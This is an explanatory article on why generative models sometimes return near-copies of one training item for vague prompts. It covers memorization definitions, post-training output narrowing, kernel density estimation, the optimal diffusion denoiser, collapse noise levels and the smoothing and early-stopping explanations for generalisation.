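# When Underspecified Prompts Collapse onto a Single Training Example

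## What it means for a generic request to return one training item

A generative model is a computer program trained on a large collection of examples to produce text, images or other media. People direct it with a prompt, usually a few words of text, and the same prompt can give a different output each time. Most prompts leave many details open. "A T-shirt" does not specify the colour, cut, wearer or background, and "tell me a joke" specifies almost nothing. Researchers call such a request underspecified because many different outputs would satisfy it equally well.

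For some underspecified prompts, a model returns the same output on nearly every try, and that output is a copy or near copy of one item in its training data. Machine-learning researchers study this behaviour because training is supposed to produce something more general than a store of examples. It also matters to copyright lawyers and to anyone who has to establish which training data shaped an output.

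### How the models produce an output

In their copyright essay *The Files Are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) describe each training example as one sample from a much larger space: a photograph of a cat is one draw from all possible cat photographs. A training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set how strongly the units of a neural network influence one another, until the outputs share statistical properties with the examples. This procedure does not separate the general properties of cats, such as fur and tails, from the details of one cat on one sofa, because both are patterns in the data.

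Many image generators, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. To train one, a program takes an image $x$ from the dataset and adds random noise $\varepsilon$ at some strength $\sigma$. It gives the network the noisy image, $x + \sigma\varepsilon$, and the image's caption $C$, and the network outputs an estimate of the clean image. The program measures the squared difference between the estimate and $x$, adjusts the network's parameters to reduce it, and repeats this with other images and noise strengths.

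To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise set by a random seed, and the network predicts the clean image underneath. The first prediction is usually a blur, because almost any picture could lie under that much noise and the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is an average over all of them. The program moves the image slightly toward the prediction, lowers the noise level and runs the network again. Each round limits what later rounds can change. Once a rough ball has appeared on the left, for example, later predictions sharpen it there. After dozens of rounds, the image is free of noise.

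The network receives the caption in each of those rounds. Researchers call this input the condition, and it can also be a class label such as "dog". *From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) describes the network as approximating the conditional score, $\nabla_x \log p(x \mid C)$, at each noise level. This score is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable given the condition, so a different condition gives a different direction at each step.

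The seed determines the details that a prompt leaves unspecified. *Manipulating Embeddings of Stable Diffusion Prompts* (2023) reports that the prompt "Single Color Ball" gave clearly different images under different seeds, and treats this variation as a sign that the prompt may lack information the user cares about.

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Given the text so far, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, a sampling procedure picks one, and the program appends it and repeats. After "once upon a", a model whose training data include fairy tales will give "time" a very high probability. Always picking the most probable token (greedy decoding) produces the same text on every run. Most other procedures draw at random according to the probabilities, which a temperature setting adjusts. A high temperature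 makes the probabilities more even, and at a low temperature the most probable token is nearly always picked.

A released chatbot has usually gone through more than one round of training. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) divides the path from data to output into stages, in which developers train a base model on a huge dataset, often fine-tune it on narrower data, and then align it, for instance by training it toward outputs that human raters prefer. Researchers call fine-tuning and alignment post-training.

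### Thousands of valid answers and one stored one

A vague prompt can return a near-copy of one training image, even though one would expect such prompts to be the safest from copying. *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation* (2025), a study of the image generator Midjourney, states the intuition that a short prompt gives more varied images because it places fewer constraints on the model. Yet when researchers at Google DeepMind typed "Ann Graham Lotz", the name of an American evangelist, into Stable Diffusion, they got back a particular photograph of her from the training set, a little grainier and slightly shifted. The prompt specified who should be in the picture but not the pose, clothes, lighting or year, and Cooper and Grimmelmann remark that it has "infinite possibilities for appropriate generations".

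Cooper and Grimmelmann define three terms that apply here. A model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model, by any means, a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. Regurgitation is the model outputting such a copy, whether or not the user wanted it, and extraction is regurgitation that a user causes on purpose. Every regurgitation is evidence of memorization, but memorization happens during training, and the item stays in the parameters even if no prompt ever brings it out. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this, imperfectly as they admit, with Google Books, which shows searchers only snippets and permanently withholds one page in ten, though its database holds complete scans.

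The economist Tyler Cowen has mocked this way of thinking, writing that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and translate the length into English, you can find today's *New York Times* in it, so why not sue the toothpick company? The essay's answer is that the measuring instructions carry all the information in his example. The same procedure can "find" any text, so it reveals nothing about the toothpick, whereas a model will yield some training items and not others. This answer is stronger for underspecified prompts, because two or three ordinary words hold far too little information to encode a photograph. If a model returns the photograph anyway, the information must have come from its parameters.

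Resemblance to training data isn't enough to make an output memorized, though. The essay also reproduces images from DALL·E 3, an OpenAI image generator, of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford. The character is instantly recognisable, which may matter a great deal to a copyright court, but the images don't meet the technical definition of memorization because no such image existed to copy. The model had combined things it learned separately.

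A prompt has collapsed when repeated generations return the same training item, or a near copy of it, whatever the random seed. Collapse is narrower than regurgitation, and a single output is not enough to identify a collapse. If a model returns a training photograph once in five hundred tries, it has regurgitated the photograph, but the prompt has not collapsed.

Some papers use "collapse" more loosely. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses "default collapse" for cases where a model's answers to neutral or underspecified prompts concentrate on one perspective, such as the individualist side of a question about family duties. This involves no stored training item, and the answers can differ in every word while still favoring the same perspective.

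### Four situations that look alike

If someone enters a prompt twenty times and gets twenty nearly identical results, at least four explanations are possible, and the outputs alone may not show which is correct.

A generic request may return one training item because of sparse coverage, meaning that the training data contain very little that fits the request. Suppose a photo collection has ten thousand pictures of dogs and only one of a man repairing an accordion. Countless different pictures would fit the prompt "a man repairing an accordion", but the model has only one example to learn from. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) explains that conditions make sparse coverage common because they restrict the model to the matching subset of the data. More specific conditions match fewer examples, and text-to-image models are the extreme case.

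*Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) studies the limiting case, in which each condition $y_i$ comes with exactly one record $x_i$. The data distribution for that condition is then a spike, $\delta(x - x_i)$, with all the probability on that record. According to the paper, results about class labels shared by thousands of images may not carry over to this case.

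A dataset may also hold many matching records that are nearly all the same item. In 2022, while preparing its image generator DALL·E 2, OpenAI generated images for 50,000 prompts from the training set and found a few hundred true copies of training images. According to its *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations*, all of the copied images had many near-duplicates in the data. For example, the data included a drawing of a clock showing one o'clock, and also the same clock showing two and three. Text datasets can be repetitive too. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a large dataset of web text.

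When most of the records matching a prompt are copies of one item, a raw count makes that part of the data look among the best covered. A more informative measure is the effective count, which is the number of distinct items that carry substantial weight for the prompt, with all copies of one item counted once. Online shops create a partial form of the same problem when they paste many designs onto one stock photograph, and Yarkoni, Sharif and Livni (2025), in *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, got a real person's face from the prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt".

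Some requests have only one right answer. A faithful model asked for the *Mona Lisa* should return it every time, and one asked for the fifty US states in alphabetical order should always give the same list. Cooper and Grimmelmann count the list of states as regurgitation, and it is, but it isn't collapse, because the request never had a range of right answers. The distinction is sometimes unclear. "A famous painting of a woman with a faint smile" could literally describe many paintings, but most people would be surprised to get anything other than the *Mona Lisa*.

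The remaining possibility is that post-training has narrowed the model's output to a few answers. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, 200 times. It returned 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it returned 37 in 52% of calls.

Random sampling cannot undo this collapse. In some tests, the prompt asked for two options in a 70/30 ratio, but the model favored one by about a million to one, a gap of 14 in natural-log probability. Restoring the ratio would take a sampling temperature near 17, and OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

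Jang and colleagues also tested the publicly released training stages of OLMo 2 and found that its sampling moved further from the requested distribution at each post-training stage. In a separate model family, a version with a great deal of extra training on ordinary code sampled about as well as its base model. This suggests that instruction training made the sampling worse, though the base models were already poor samplers.

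For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by four developers, using requests such as "Write a story". Half the stories contained a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including the names Elias, Mara and Elara. "Elias" appeared about 900 times as often as it does in contemporary published novels.

Hamilton and Mimno found no single lighthouse story that OLMo 3, one of the four models, could be copying. They were able to check because its training data are public. Of the 78,958 stories they found in its post-training data, 3,053 contained at least one of the eleven words, and these were scattered across many genres. They suspect that alignment steers models away from the copyrighted characters and adult material in much of the rest, but they did not test this. In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*,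 Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) found similar habits across 20 models, and when they banned the usual names, the models concentrated on new ones.

Some of this narrowing is harmless, because a model that stops giving wrong answers also becomes less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) separated this effect from the rest of the narrowing in OLMo 3 by measuring variety among correct answers only. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the lost variety was still missing among the correct answers. On short programming problems the figure was 38%, so most of the loss there was in variety among errors.

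The measurements also need a fair baseline. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a well-known study of similarity across models compared answers to one prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. Answers to the same prompt will look similar in that comparison even when they are reasonably diverse.

### Broad requests and thin data

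A prompt can be underspecified without having sparse coverage, and vice versa, because underspecification depends on how a person reads the prompt, while coverage depends on the training data that match it.

For *GRADE*, a method for measuring variety in image models, Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024) wrote prompts that name an object, leave its attributes open, and put it in either a familiar or an odd setting. For example, "a cookie during Christmas festivities" and "a cookie in a volcano crater" leave the cookie's shape equally open. To check that the settings really differed, they counted how often the nouns in each prompt occur together in LAION-5B, a web-scraped collection of captioned images. The average was 30,655 for the familiar prompts and 956 for the odd ones. Even 956 is far more than one, so neither group is sparse in the accordion sense, but the amount of data behind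 equally open requests differed by a factor of about thirty.

Plentiful training data don't guarantee varied output either. Rassin and colleagues report a case in which 98% of the generated cookies were round. They attribute this largely to training captions that say "cookie" without mentioning the shape, so that the word comes to mean the usual kind. The images share a shape, but that doesn't make them copies of a training photograph.

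Collapse requires a request that seems broad to the user but matches only one distinct training item. A broad request that matches many different items gives varied outputs or, at worst, similar ones, such as a series of round cookies. A narrow request that matches one item gives a copy, but the user asked for it. "A cookie in a bakery" and "a man repairing an accordion" seem equally open to the person typing them, and most users have no way to look up what the dataset holds for either.

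## What density estimation predicts for a perfectly fitted model

Density estimation predicts that a model fitted perfectly to its training data would return only training items that match the prompt. Its outputs would vary from one try to the next only if more than one distinct item matched.

### Bumps on data points

Statisticians often have a finite set of examples and want the distribution behind them, including the probability of values that nobody has recorded yet. Murray Rosenblatt in 1956 and Emanuel Parzen in 1962 independently proposed a simple way to get it, which statisticians now call kernel density estimation. The method puts a small bump of probability on each example and adds up the bumps. With $n$ examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$, each a list of $d$ numbers, the estimate at a point $x$ is

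$$\hat p_h(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right).$$

The kernel $K$ is the shape of the bump, usually a Gaussian bell curve, and the bandwidth $h$ is its width. You can draw a new value from the estimate by picking one of the examples at random and adding random noise of size $h$ to it.

Suppose we estimate the distribution of height from a sample of fifty people. With a bandwidth $h$ of five centimeters, the bumps centered on each person's height merge into a smooth hill, and the estimate gives sensible probabilities for heights that none of the fifty people has. With a bandwidth of a hundredth of a millimeter, the estimate is a row of separate spikes, and heights between them get practically zero probability. As $h$ goes to zero, the estimate approaches the empirical distribution, which puts equal probability on each record and none anywhere else.

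A good bandwidth is wide enough for neighboring bumps to overlap but narrow enough to keep real features from blurring together. For a fixed dimension $d$ and large $n$, the bandwidth that minimizes average squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/(d+4)}$. Halving it therefore takes $2^{d+4}$ times as much data, or 32 times as much in one dimension and 16,384 times in ten.

Bernard Silverman's textbook *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis* (1986) has a well-known table of what this costs. Silverman asked how many points from a standard Gaussian distribution it takes to estimate the density at its center with a relative mean squared error below 0.1, using a Gaussian kernel and the best possible bandwidth. The answer is 4 points in one dimension, 19 in two, 768 in five and 842,000 in ten. For this setup the error has an exact formula, so the figures are easy to check:

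$$\left[(1+h^2)^{-d/2} - 1\right]^2 + \frac{1}{n}\left[h^{-d}(h^2+2)^{-d/2} - (1+h^2)^{-d}\right].$$

The first term is the error from blurring and the second is the error from having few points. For $d = 10$ and $n = 842{,}000$, the smallest relative mean squared error over all bandwidths is 0.100, at $h \approx 0.26$. For $d = 1$, four points are enough to meet the target, and three fall just short. The target is lenient, because a relative mean squared error of 0.1 means a typical error of about 30%. A 32 by 32 pixel color image, tiny by current standards, has 3,072 dimensions.

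With that many dimensions and any realistic amount of data, each example is far from all the others, and the estimate at a given point rests on very few of them. The share that example $i$ contributes at $x$ is

$$w_i = \frac{K\!\left(\frac{x - x_i}{h}\right)}{\sum_j K\!\left(\frac{x - x_j}{h}\right)}.$$

Biroli and Mézard (2024), in *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, worked out how these shares behave when both $n$ and $d$ are large. Above a threshold bandwidth, many examples each contribute a little, while below it the few examples nearest to $x$ supply almost the whole estimate. For one of their test cases, 164 points from a Gaussian distribution in 51 dimensions, their theory puts the threshold at about 1.37. In the cases they analyzed, the bandwidth that minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the estimate lies below the threshold. So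 even a well-tuned estimate in high dimensions depends on a few examples at any given point.

### Adding the prompt

A prompt asks for one part of the distribution. To estimate that part, statisticians weight each record by how closely its condition matches the requested one. Let each record be a pair $(c_i, x_i)$, where $c_i$ is the caption as a list of numbers and $x_i$ is the picture. The conditional estimator is

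$$\hat p(x \mid c) = \frac{\sum_i K_b(c - c_i)\, K_h(x - x_i)}{\sum_i K_b(c - c_i)},$$

with one bandwidth, $b$, for captions and another, $h$, for pictures. Write $u_i(c)$ for record $i$'s share of the denominator. The formula becomes $\hat p(x \mid c) = \sum_i u_i(c)\, K_h(x - x_i)$, the same set of bumps as before but with unequal heights. If record 1 has nearly all the weight, so that $u_1(c) \approx 1$, the estimate reduces to $K_h(x - x_1)$, a single bump on that record.

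Because the estimator divides by the total weight, it produces a complete distribution even where data is sparse and no record matches the prompt well. Suppose the three captions nearest to a prompt are at distances 2, 3 and 4, and the caption kernel is Gaussian with a bandwidth of 0.5. Before the division, their weights are tiny, proportional to $e^{-8}$, $e^{-18}$ and $e^{-32}$. Afterwards, the nearest caption has 99.995% of the weight, and the estimate is a bump centered on its picture. If a thousand captions were all at distance 2, each would have about a thousandth of the weight, and the estimate would spread over a thousand pictures.

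The effective count puts a number on this difference. Add together the weights of all copies of the same item, so that each distinct item $j$ has one weight $W_j$, and compute

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j W_j^2}.$$

Suppose a prompt matches 1,000 records equally well, and 900 of them are copies of one picture while the other 100 are all different. The copied picture has weight 0.9 and each of the others has weight 0.001. The squared weights sum to $0.81 + 100 \times 0.000001 = 0.8101$, so the effective count is about 1.2. If all 1,000 pictures are different, the sum is $1{,}000 \times 0.000001 = 0.001$, so the effective count is 1,000.

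The formula gives 1,000 in both cases unless the copies are merged first. The result also depends on what counts as a copy. The clock drawings that OpenAI found, identical except for the hour, are one item under a loose standard and several under a strict one. Repeats can still be frequent when the effective count is above one. If 500 of the 1,000 records are copies of one picture and the rest are all different, the count is about 4, but that picture still accounts for half of the estimate.

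The formula is a standard measure of diversity. Ecologists use it for populations, as in *Diversity Waves in Collapse-Driven Population Dynamics*. Physicists call the sum of squares a participation ratio, and Biroli and Mézard apply it to kernel weights without merging copies. For their 164 points at a bandwidth of 0.9, their formula gives an average sum of squares of about 0.56, equivalent to fewer than two equally weighted points.

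Papers on memorization don't normally report an effective count. The closest measure is the average largest weight, which *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (Dodson, Gao and colleagues, 2026) computes for sets of training images. This works when all the images are different. But with 900 copies of one picture, no copy could have a weight above 1/900, so the measure would indicate variety where there is almost none.

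### The denoiser with the lowest possible loss

A diffusion model stores network parameters and no bumps, but its training loss, the squared error against the clean image, has the kernel estimate as its solution. Fix a noise strength $\sigma$ and one particular noisy image $x$. Any training item $x_i$ could lie underneath it, provided the program happened to add the noise $\varepsilon = (x - x_i)/\sigma$. For Gaussian noise, the probability of that draw is proportional to $e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}$. If the network outputs $m$ for this noisy image, its average loss there is proportional to

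$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2 / 2\sigma^2}\, \|m - x_i\|^2 .$$

This is a quadratic function of $m$ with a single lowest point. Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$m_\sigma(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x,\sigma)\, x_i, \qquad w_i(x,\sigma) = \frac{e^{-\|x - x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j} e^{-\|x - x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}} .$$

This kind of weighting, which exponentiates a set of scores and divides each result by their total, is called a softmax. The function $m_\sigma$ is the optimal denoiser. Its weights are the kernel shares from before, with the noise strength as the bandwidth.

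Elizbar Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson each proposed an average of this form in 1964 as a way to estimate a function from scattered measurements. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Nadaraya-Watson kernel smoothing as a random energy model*, showed that it also has a phase in which many data points share the weight and a phase in which only a few matter. Their numerical tests needed about 485 million data points to reach 200 dimensions, and each simulation took around 90 hours on a 32-core machine. They also point out that a closely related method, kernel ridge regression, can sometimes reach a given accuracy with far less data. The need for exponentially many data points therefore comes from averaging directly over examples, and other ways of learning from the same examples may avoid it.

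At very high noise all the exponentials are close to one, the weights are equal, and the optimal denoiser outputs the average of the whole training set. As the noise falls, the nearest item takes over. The ratio of two weights is

$$\frac{w_j}{w_i} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x - x_j\|^2 - \|x - x_i\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

If the squared distance to item $j$ is larger than the squared distance to item $i$ by 2, item $j$ has 37% as much weight as item $i$ at $\sigma = 1$, under 2% as much at $\sigma = 0.5$, and $e^{-100}$ times as much at $\sigma = 0.1$. For any gap in squared distance, however small, this ratio approaches zero as $\sigma$ does.

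To generate an image, the program follows the equation

$$\frac{dx}{d\sigma} = \frac{x - m_\sigma(x)}{\sigma}$$

from high noise down to zero. Once one item has practically all the weight, $m_\sigma(x) = x_1$, and the solution is $x - x_1 = \text{constant} \times \sigma$. Halving the noise halves the distance to the training item, and at zero noise the distance is zero, so the output is the training item itself.

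A perfectly fitted model's generating process exactly reverses the process of adding noise, so at each noise level its outputs follow the noised training set, which is a kernel density estimate with bandwidth $\sigma$. At zero noise they follow the empirical distribution, so each training item comes up in proportion to its number of copies. A picture that makes up 90% of the records matching a prompt comes up on 90% of tries. Stopping generation early doesn't help, because the output is then a training item with some noise still on it.

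The random seed therefore only determines which training item the path ends on. *Smoothing the Score Function to Enhance Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Zhou, Zhang and Wright, 2026) describes how abrupt this selection is at low noise. When a noisy image is about equally far from two training items, a tiny change to it can make the optimal denoiser's output jump from one item to the other.

Dodson and colleagues computed the optimal denoiser for 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs, and gave it noisy versions of other CIFAR-10 images. They counted an output as memorized if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Below a noise strength of about 0.3, on a scale that runs up to 80, nearly 100% of outputs were memorized, so the denoiser almost always turned a slightly noisy photograph it had no copy of into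 a different photograph from its training set.

*Beyond Sample Copying* notes that the optimal denoiser for a given condition averages only the training items that satisfy it. If exactly one item does, its weight is 1 for every noisy image and every noise strength, so $m_\sigma(x) = x_1$ from the first step, and the first prediction is the finished picture instead of the usual blur. The example with 900 copies comes close to this. At high noise the weights equal the shares of the data, so the first prediction is 90% the copied picture and 10% an average of the other hundred.

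When every caption has exactly one picture, the training loss at the training captions also directly measures memorization. Normally the loss can't reach zero, because several pictures could have produced the same noisy input and no single prediction fits them all. With one picture per caption, there is no such ambiguity. According to *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features*, a small enough loss across all noise levels then forces the samples for a caption toward its one picture.

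Taken literally, this theory predicts that a perfectly fitted model would copy a training image for nearly every caption it trained on, vague or detailed, because large text-to-image datasets give most pictures their own caption. The loss doesn't constrain the output for prompts that aren't training captions. For those prompts, the kernel estimator's output depends on its caption bandwidth, and a network's output depends on how it learned to interpolate between captions. The theory doesn't specify that interpolation, so it can't predict whether "a T-shirt" matches one training record or ten thousand.

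### How much noise remains when a path commits to one item

A path starts near the average of all the matching items and ends exactly on one of them. *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024) calculates when the path's destination becomes fixed. In its account, a path first settles on a broad class, such as horses rather than cars, and only later on a particular training image. The paper calls the second event the collapse. It happens on every path of a perfectly fitted model, even if different seeds lead to different items, so it differs from the collapse of a prompt. The noise strength at which it happens is the collapse noise level, $\sigma_c$.

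Their argument compares volumes. Adding noise of strength $\sigma$ to a training item spreads it into a cloud. In high dimensions, nearly all of the cloud lies in a thin shell at distance $\sigma\sqrt{d}$ from the item. The cloud takes up a volume of about $(2\pi e \sigma^2)^{d/2}$, and $N$ clouds that don't overlap take up $N$ times as much. If the data are Gaussian with standard deviation $s$ in each dimension, the true distribution with the same noise added has volume $(2\pi e (s^2 + \sigma^2))^{d/2}$.

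At high noise the clouds overlap so heavily that together they look just like the noised true distribution, and nothing ties the path to one item. At low noise the clouds are separate islands, and a path on one of them stays there. The changeover comes when the $N$ clouds have just enough volume to cover the true distribution:

$$N\,(\sigma_c^2)^{d/2} = (s^2 + \sigma_c^2)^{d/2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \sigma_c = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N^{2/d} - 1}} .$$

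If $\ln N$ is much smaller than $d$, as it is for any realistic set of images, $N^{2/d} - 1$ is close to $2 \ln N / d$. The typical distance between two items is $D = s\sqrt{2d}$. Substituting both gives

$$\sigma_c \approx \frac{D}{2\sqrt{\ln N}} .$$

A rough calculation with the softmax weights also gives the formula above. For a noisy version of item 1, each rival's average weight relative to item 1 is about $e^{-D^2/4\sigma^2}$. There are about $N$ rivals, so their combined weight matches that of item 1 when $N e^{-D^2/4\sigma^2} = 1$.

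The collapse noise level is about $0.33D$ for $N = 10$ and about $0.13D$ for $N = 1{,}000{,}000$, so 100,000 times as much data lowers it only by a factor of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4. For $N = 1$ the logarithm is zero and the formula gives no finite value. This fits the earlier result that a single matching item has all the weight at every noise level, which means the path is collapsed from the start.

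For Gaussian data with 3,072 dimensions and a million items, $\sigma_c$ is about $10.5s$, so a perfectly fitted model settles on one training item while the noise is still about ten times as large as the variation in the data. Delaying this until the noise was only as large as that variation would require $2^{1536}$ items, a number with 463 digits.

These figures depend on several assumptions. Biroli and colleagues assume that the network has learned the exact optimum. They derive the formula for data from two equally large Gaussian clusters, with independent examples, in a limit where $N$ grows exponentially with $d$. They describe their main results as having the rigor of theoretical physics, meaning that the steps are standard in that field but don't amount to a mathematical proof. Their paper gives the collapse as a time on a diffusion schedule,

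$$t_C = \frac12 \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{s^2}{N^{2/d} - 1}\right),$$

and one has to convert this to noise strength relative to the clean data, $\sqrt{e^{2t} - 1}$, to get the expression for $\sigma_c$. The version with $D$ doesn't appear there. It follows from theirs only when $\ln N$ is much smaller than $d$. With just ten items the changeover is gradual, and the formula gives no more than its rough position. Independence matters as well, because copies add no volume, so $N$ should count distinct items.

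Real images aren't Gaussian, so the paper also tests the idea on photographs. Biroli and colleagues trained networks on small sets, such as 2,000 pictures of lesser pandas and seashores, and 200 pictures of churches and conference rooms. They ran each path to an intermediate time, split it into two copies, and continued the copies with separate random noise. If both copies ended on the same training image, the path had already committed to that image before the split. They also recorded when each path's nearest training image last changed. The two methods agreed well with each other and with a prediction from the volume argument that used an entropy estimated from the data instead of the Gaussian formula.

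The datasets were deliberately small because the network could not fit the optimum closely enough with more images. The same kind of network produced new pictures when it was trained on 40,000 images of churches and conference rooms instead of 200. The tests therefore support the calculation for networks that fit their data, but they do not show whether it holds for large released models.

Dodson and colleagues prove a result that requires neither Gaussian data nor an infinite limit. They add noise to a training item and show that the item keeps at least a chosen share of the softmax weight, with a chosen probability, as long as the noise strength is below the distance to the nearest other item divided by a constant. For 1,000 items, a share of 95% and a probability of 95%, the constant is about 9.8. On 20 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, this guarantee held on average up to a noise strength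 of 2.25. A companion bound guarantees that the share has dropped below 60%, but only above a noise strength of 22.54.

The true changeover lies in that tenfold gap. With pixel values between −1 and 1 and a typical spread of about 0.5, the Gaussian formula gives roughly 7.5 for 1,000 images, which falls inside the gap. The Gaussian formula uses one typical distance for all items, but in the bound of Dodson and colleagues, the guaranteed range grows in proportion to the distance to the nearest neighbor. An example whose nearest neighbor is twice as far away as usual is therefore guaranteed to dominate the optimal denoiser up to twice the noise strength.

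Images also vary in far fewer ways than their pixel count suggests, since most combinations of pixel values look like static. *Analysis of Diffusion Models for Manifold Data* (2025) repeats the calculation for data that occupy a surface with only $p$ dimensions inside the full $d$-dimensional space. The number of samples needed to postpone the collapse then grows like $e^p$ instead of $e^d$. This number is much smaller but still exponential in $p$, and $p$ is hard to determine for photographs. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) applies the same method to models that handle more than one kind of data.

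These results describe a network at the minimum of its training loss. The networks in everyday use don't reach that minimum, and they smooth over the gaps between training items. In *Generating High Fidelity Data from Low-density Regions using Diffusion Models*, Sehwag, Hazirbas and colleagues (2022) steered trained models toward sparse parts of standard image datasets. The models produced new pictures there, whereas a perfectly fitted model would have had only a few items to copy.

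## Why trained networks usually generalise, and where they still copy

A network generalises when its outputs are new but could plausibly have come from the same source as the training examples. A network at the minimum of its training loss would copy every time, but most images from trained generators don't match anything in the training data. Kamb and Ganguli (2024) point out in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models* that any originality must come from a failure to reach that minimum. The puzzle is why this failure produces sensible faces and frogs when it could just as easily produce garbage.

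The three main explanations for why trained networks usually generalise are that they blur the boundaries between training images, that training stops before copying starts, and that the architecture can't represent the copying solution. These explanations are compatible, and all rely on the network having many different items to learn from.

### Blurring the boundaries between images

At low noise, the softmax in the optimal denoiser puts nearly all its weight on the nearest training image. Zhou and colleagues argue that a neural network learns a smoother function, in which several nearby images still have some influence. Smoothing is any departure from the optimal denoiser that spreads probability from the training items to the space between them.

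One experiment tested how far a trained network departs from the optimum. Faint noise was added to 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the direction in which the network moved each noisy image was compared with the direction straight back to the original. At a noise strength of 0.01, the two directions differed by about 43 degrees on average. They differed by about 6 degrees for a network trained on only 1,200 photographs of pet cats and caracals (a long-eared wild cat), and that network visibly reproduced its training photographs. A small training set has few boundaries between images, so a network can fit every boundary.

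An angle of 43 degrees shows that the network misses the optimum, but an inaccurate network would miss it too. Zhou and colleagues tested the boundaries directly. They placed two noisy points close together, one on each side of the midpoint between two training images, and measured how far apart a single generation step moved them. At low noise, the optimal denoiser moved them far apart, while the trained networks separated them much less. The test used the cats and caracals, though, where the standard network did copy, so a smooth boundary between two photographs evidently doesn't stop a network from copying either one.

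They also studied smoothing without a neural network, by dividing the exponents in the softmax by a temperature $T$. If one image has $e^{-100}$ times the weight of another, $T = 100$ raises that ratio to $e^{-1}$, or 37%. They generated images with the exact formula for 10,000 CIFAR-10 training images, over 116 noise levels from 50 down to 0.01, and recorded when a single training image first held more than 95% of the weight. With the standard formula ($T = 1$), this happened at step 35, when the picture was still mostly noise. If each step covers one noise level, the noise level was then about 3.7, close to the 3.2 that the Gaussian formula for the collapse noise level gives for 10,000 images with a typical pixel spread of 0.25.

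In another run they removed the noise level from the formula's inputs, so that each training image counted at the noise level that best suited its distance. The paper calls this "noise unconditioning", which has nothing to do with prompts or class labels. One image still took over, but later. A temperature of 500 also delayed the takeover considerably, and at 1,000 no image took over. However, many of the pictures at 1,000 had no recognizable content, so smoothing alone doesn't guarantee a good image.

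Smoothing also depends on having other training examples close enough to blend with. Suppose the next-closest example to one training image has $e^{-10}$ times its weight, and the next-closest to an isolated image has $e^{-100}$ times its weight. A temperature of 10 raises these relative weights to 37% and 0.005%, so the isolated image still dominates. Zhou and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which the memorized images were typically either far from all others or repeated in the dataset.

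Blending training images with their nearest neighbors can reduce copying, but not when those neighbors are duplicates. Three pictures of cars recur in CIFAR-10, two of them more than 50 times. Zhou and colleagues generated 100,000 images from each of several models, searched for near copies of training images and checked the candidates by eye. The standard model produced 514 copies, of which about 190 were of the three cars. A model trained to blend each image with its 30 nearest neighbors produced 426, of which about 250 were of the cars. Blending cut the other copies by almost half, from 324 to 172, but did not reduce copies of the cars. When a picture appears more than 50 times, its 30 nearest neighbors are all the same picture, so blending them leaves the picture unchanged. Zhou and colleagues recommend removing duplicates before training.

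### Copying starts late

If a network eventually finds the sharp boundaries, how long it trains matters. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained the same network on sets of 128 to 32,768 CelebA celebrity portraits, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels in grayscale. They generated 10,000 images at various points in training and counted copies with the same one-third test on nearest neighbors as Dodson and colleagues.

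Image quality leveled off after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of dataset size. Copies began to appear after about 300 steps per training image, or 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 3 million for 10,000. Between these two points the network makes good new pictures, and this period lengthens as the dataset grows. By these figures, a network trained on fewer than roughly 330 images starts copying before its pictures are good.

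Bonnaire and colleagues ran the whole dataset through the network at every step, so that it saw each image equally often whatever the dataset's size. The time to memorize still grew in proportion to the number of images. This rules out the explanation that memorization takes longer on larger datasets because the network sees each image less often.

Their own explanation is that the optimal denoiser has a smooth part, which would be nearly the same for any large sample of faces, and a jagged part, which depends on the particular faces in the sample. Neural networks learn smooth functions first. To show this mathematically, they used a random-feature network, a simplified two-layer network whose first layer stays fixed at random values, so only the second layer learns. Its training equations are linear, so the training error splits into independent components that shrink like $e^{-\lambda \tau}$,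 where $\tau$ is training time and $\lambda$ is a component's learning rate. A component therefore takes about $1/\lambda$ to learn. In a wide network, the rates fall into two well-separated groups. The fast group captures the general shape of the data, at a speed that doesn't depend on the number of examples. The slow group captures the individual examples, in a time proportional to their number.

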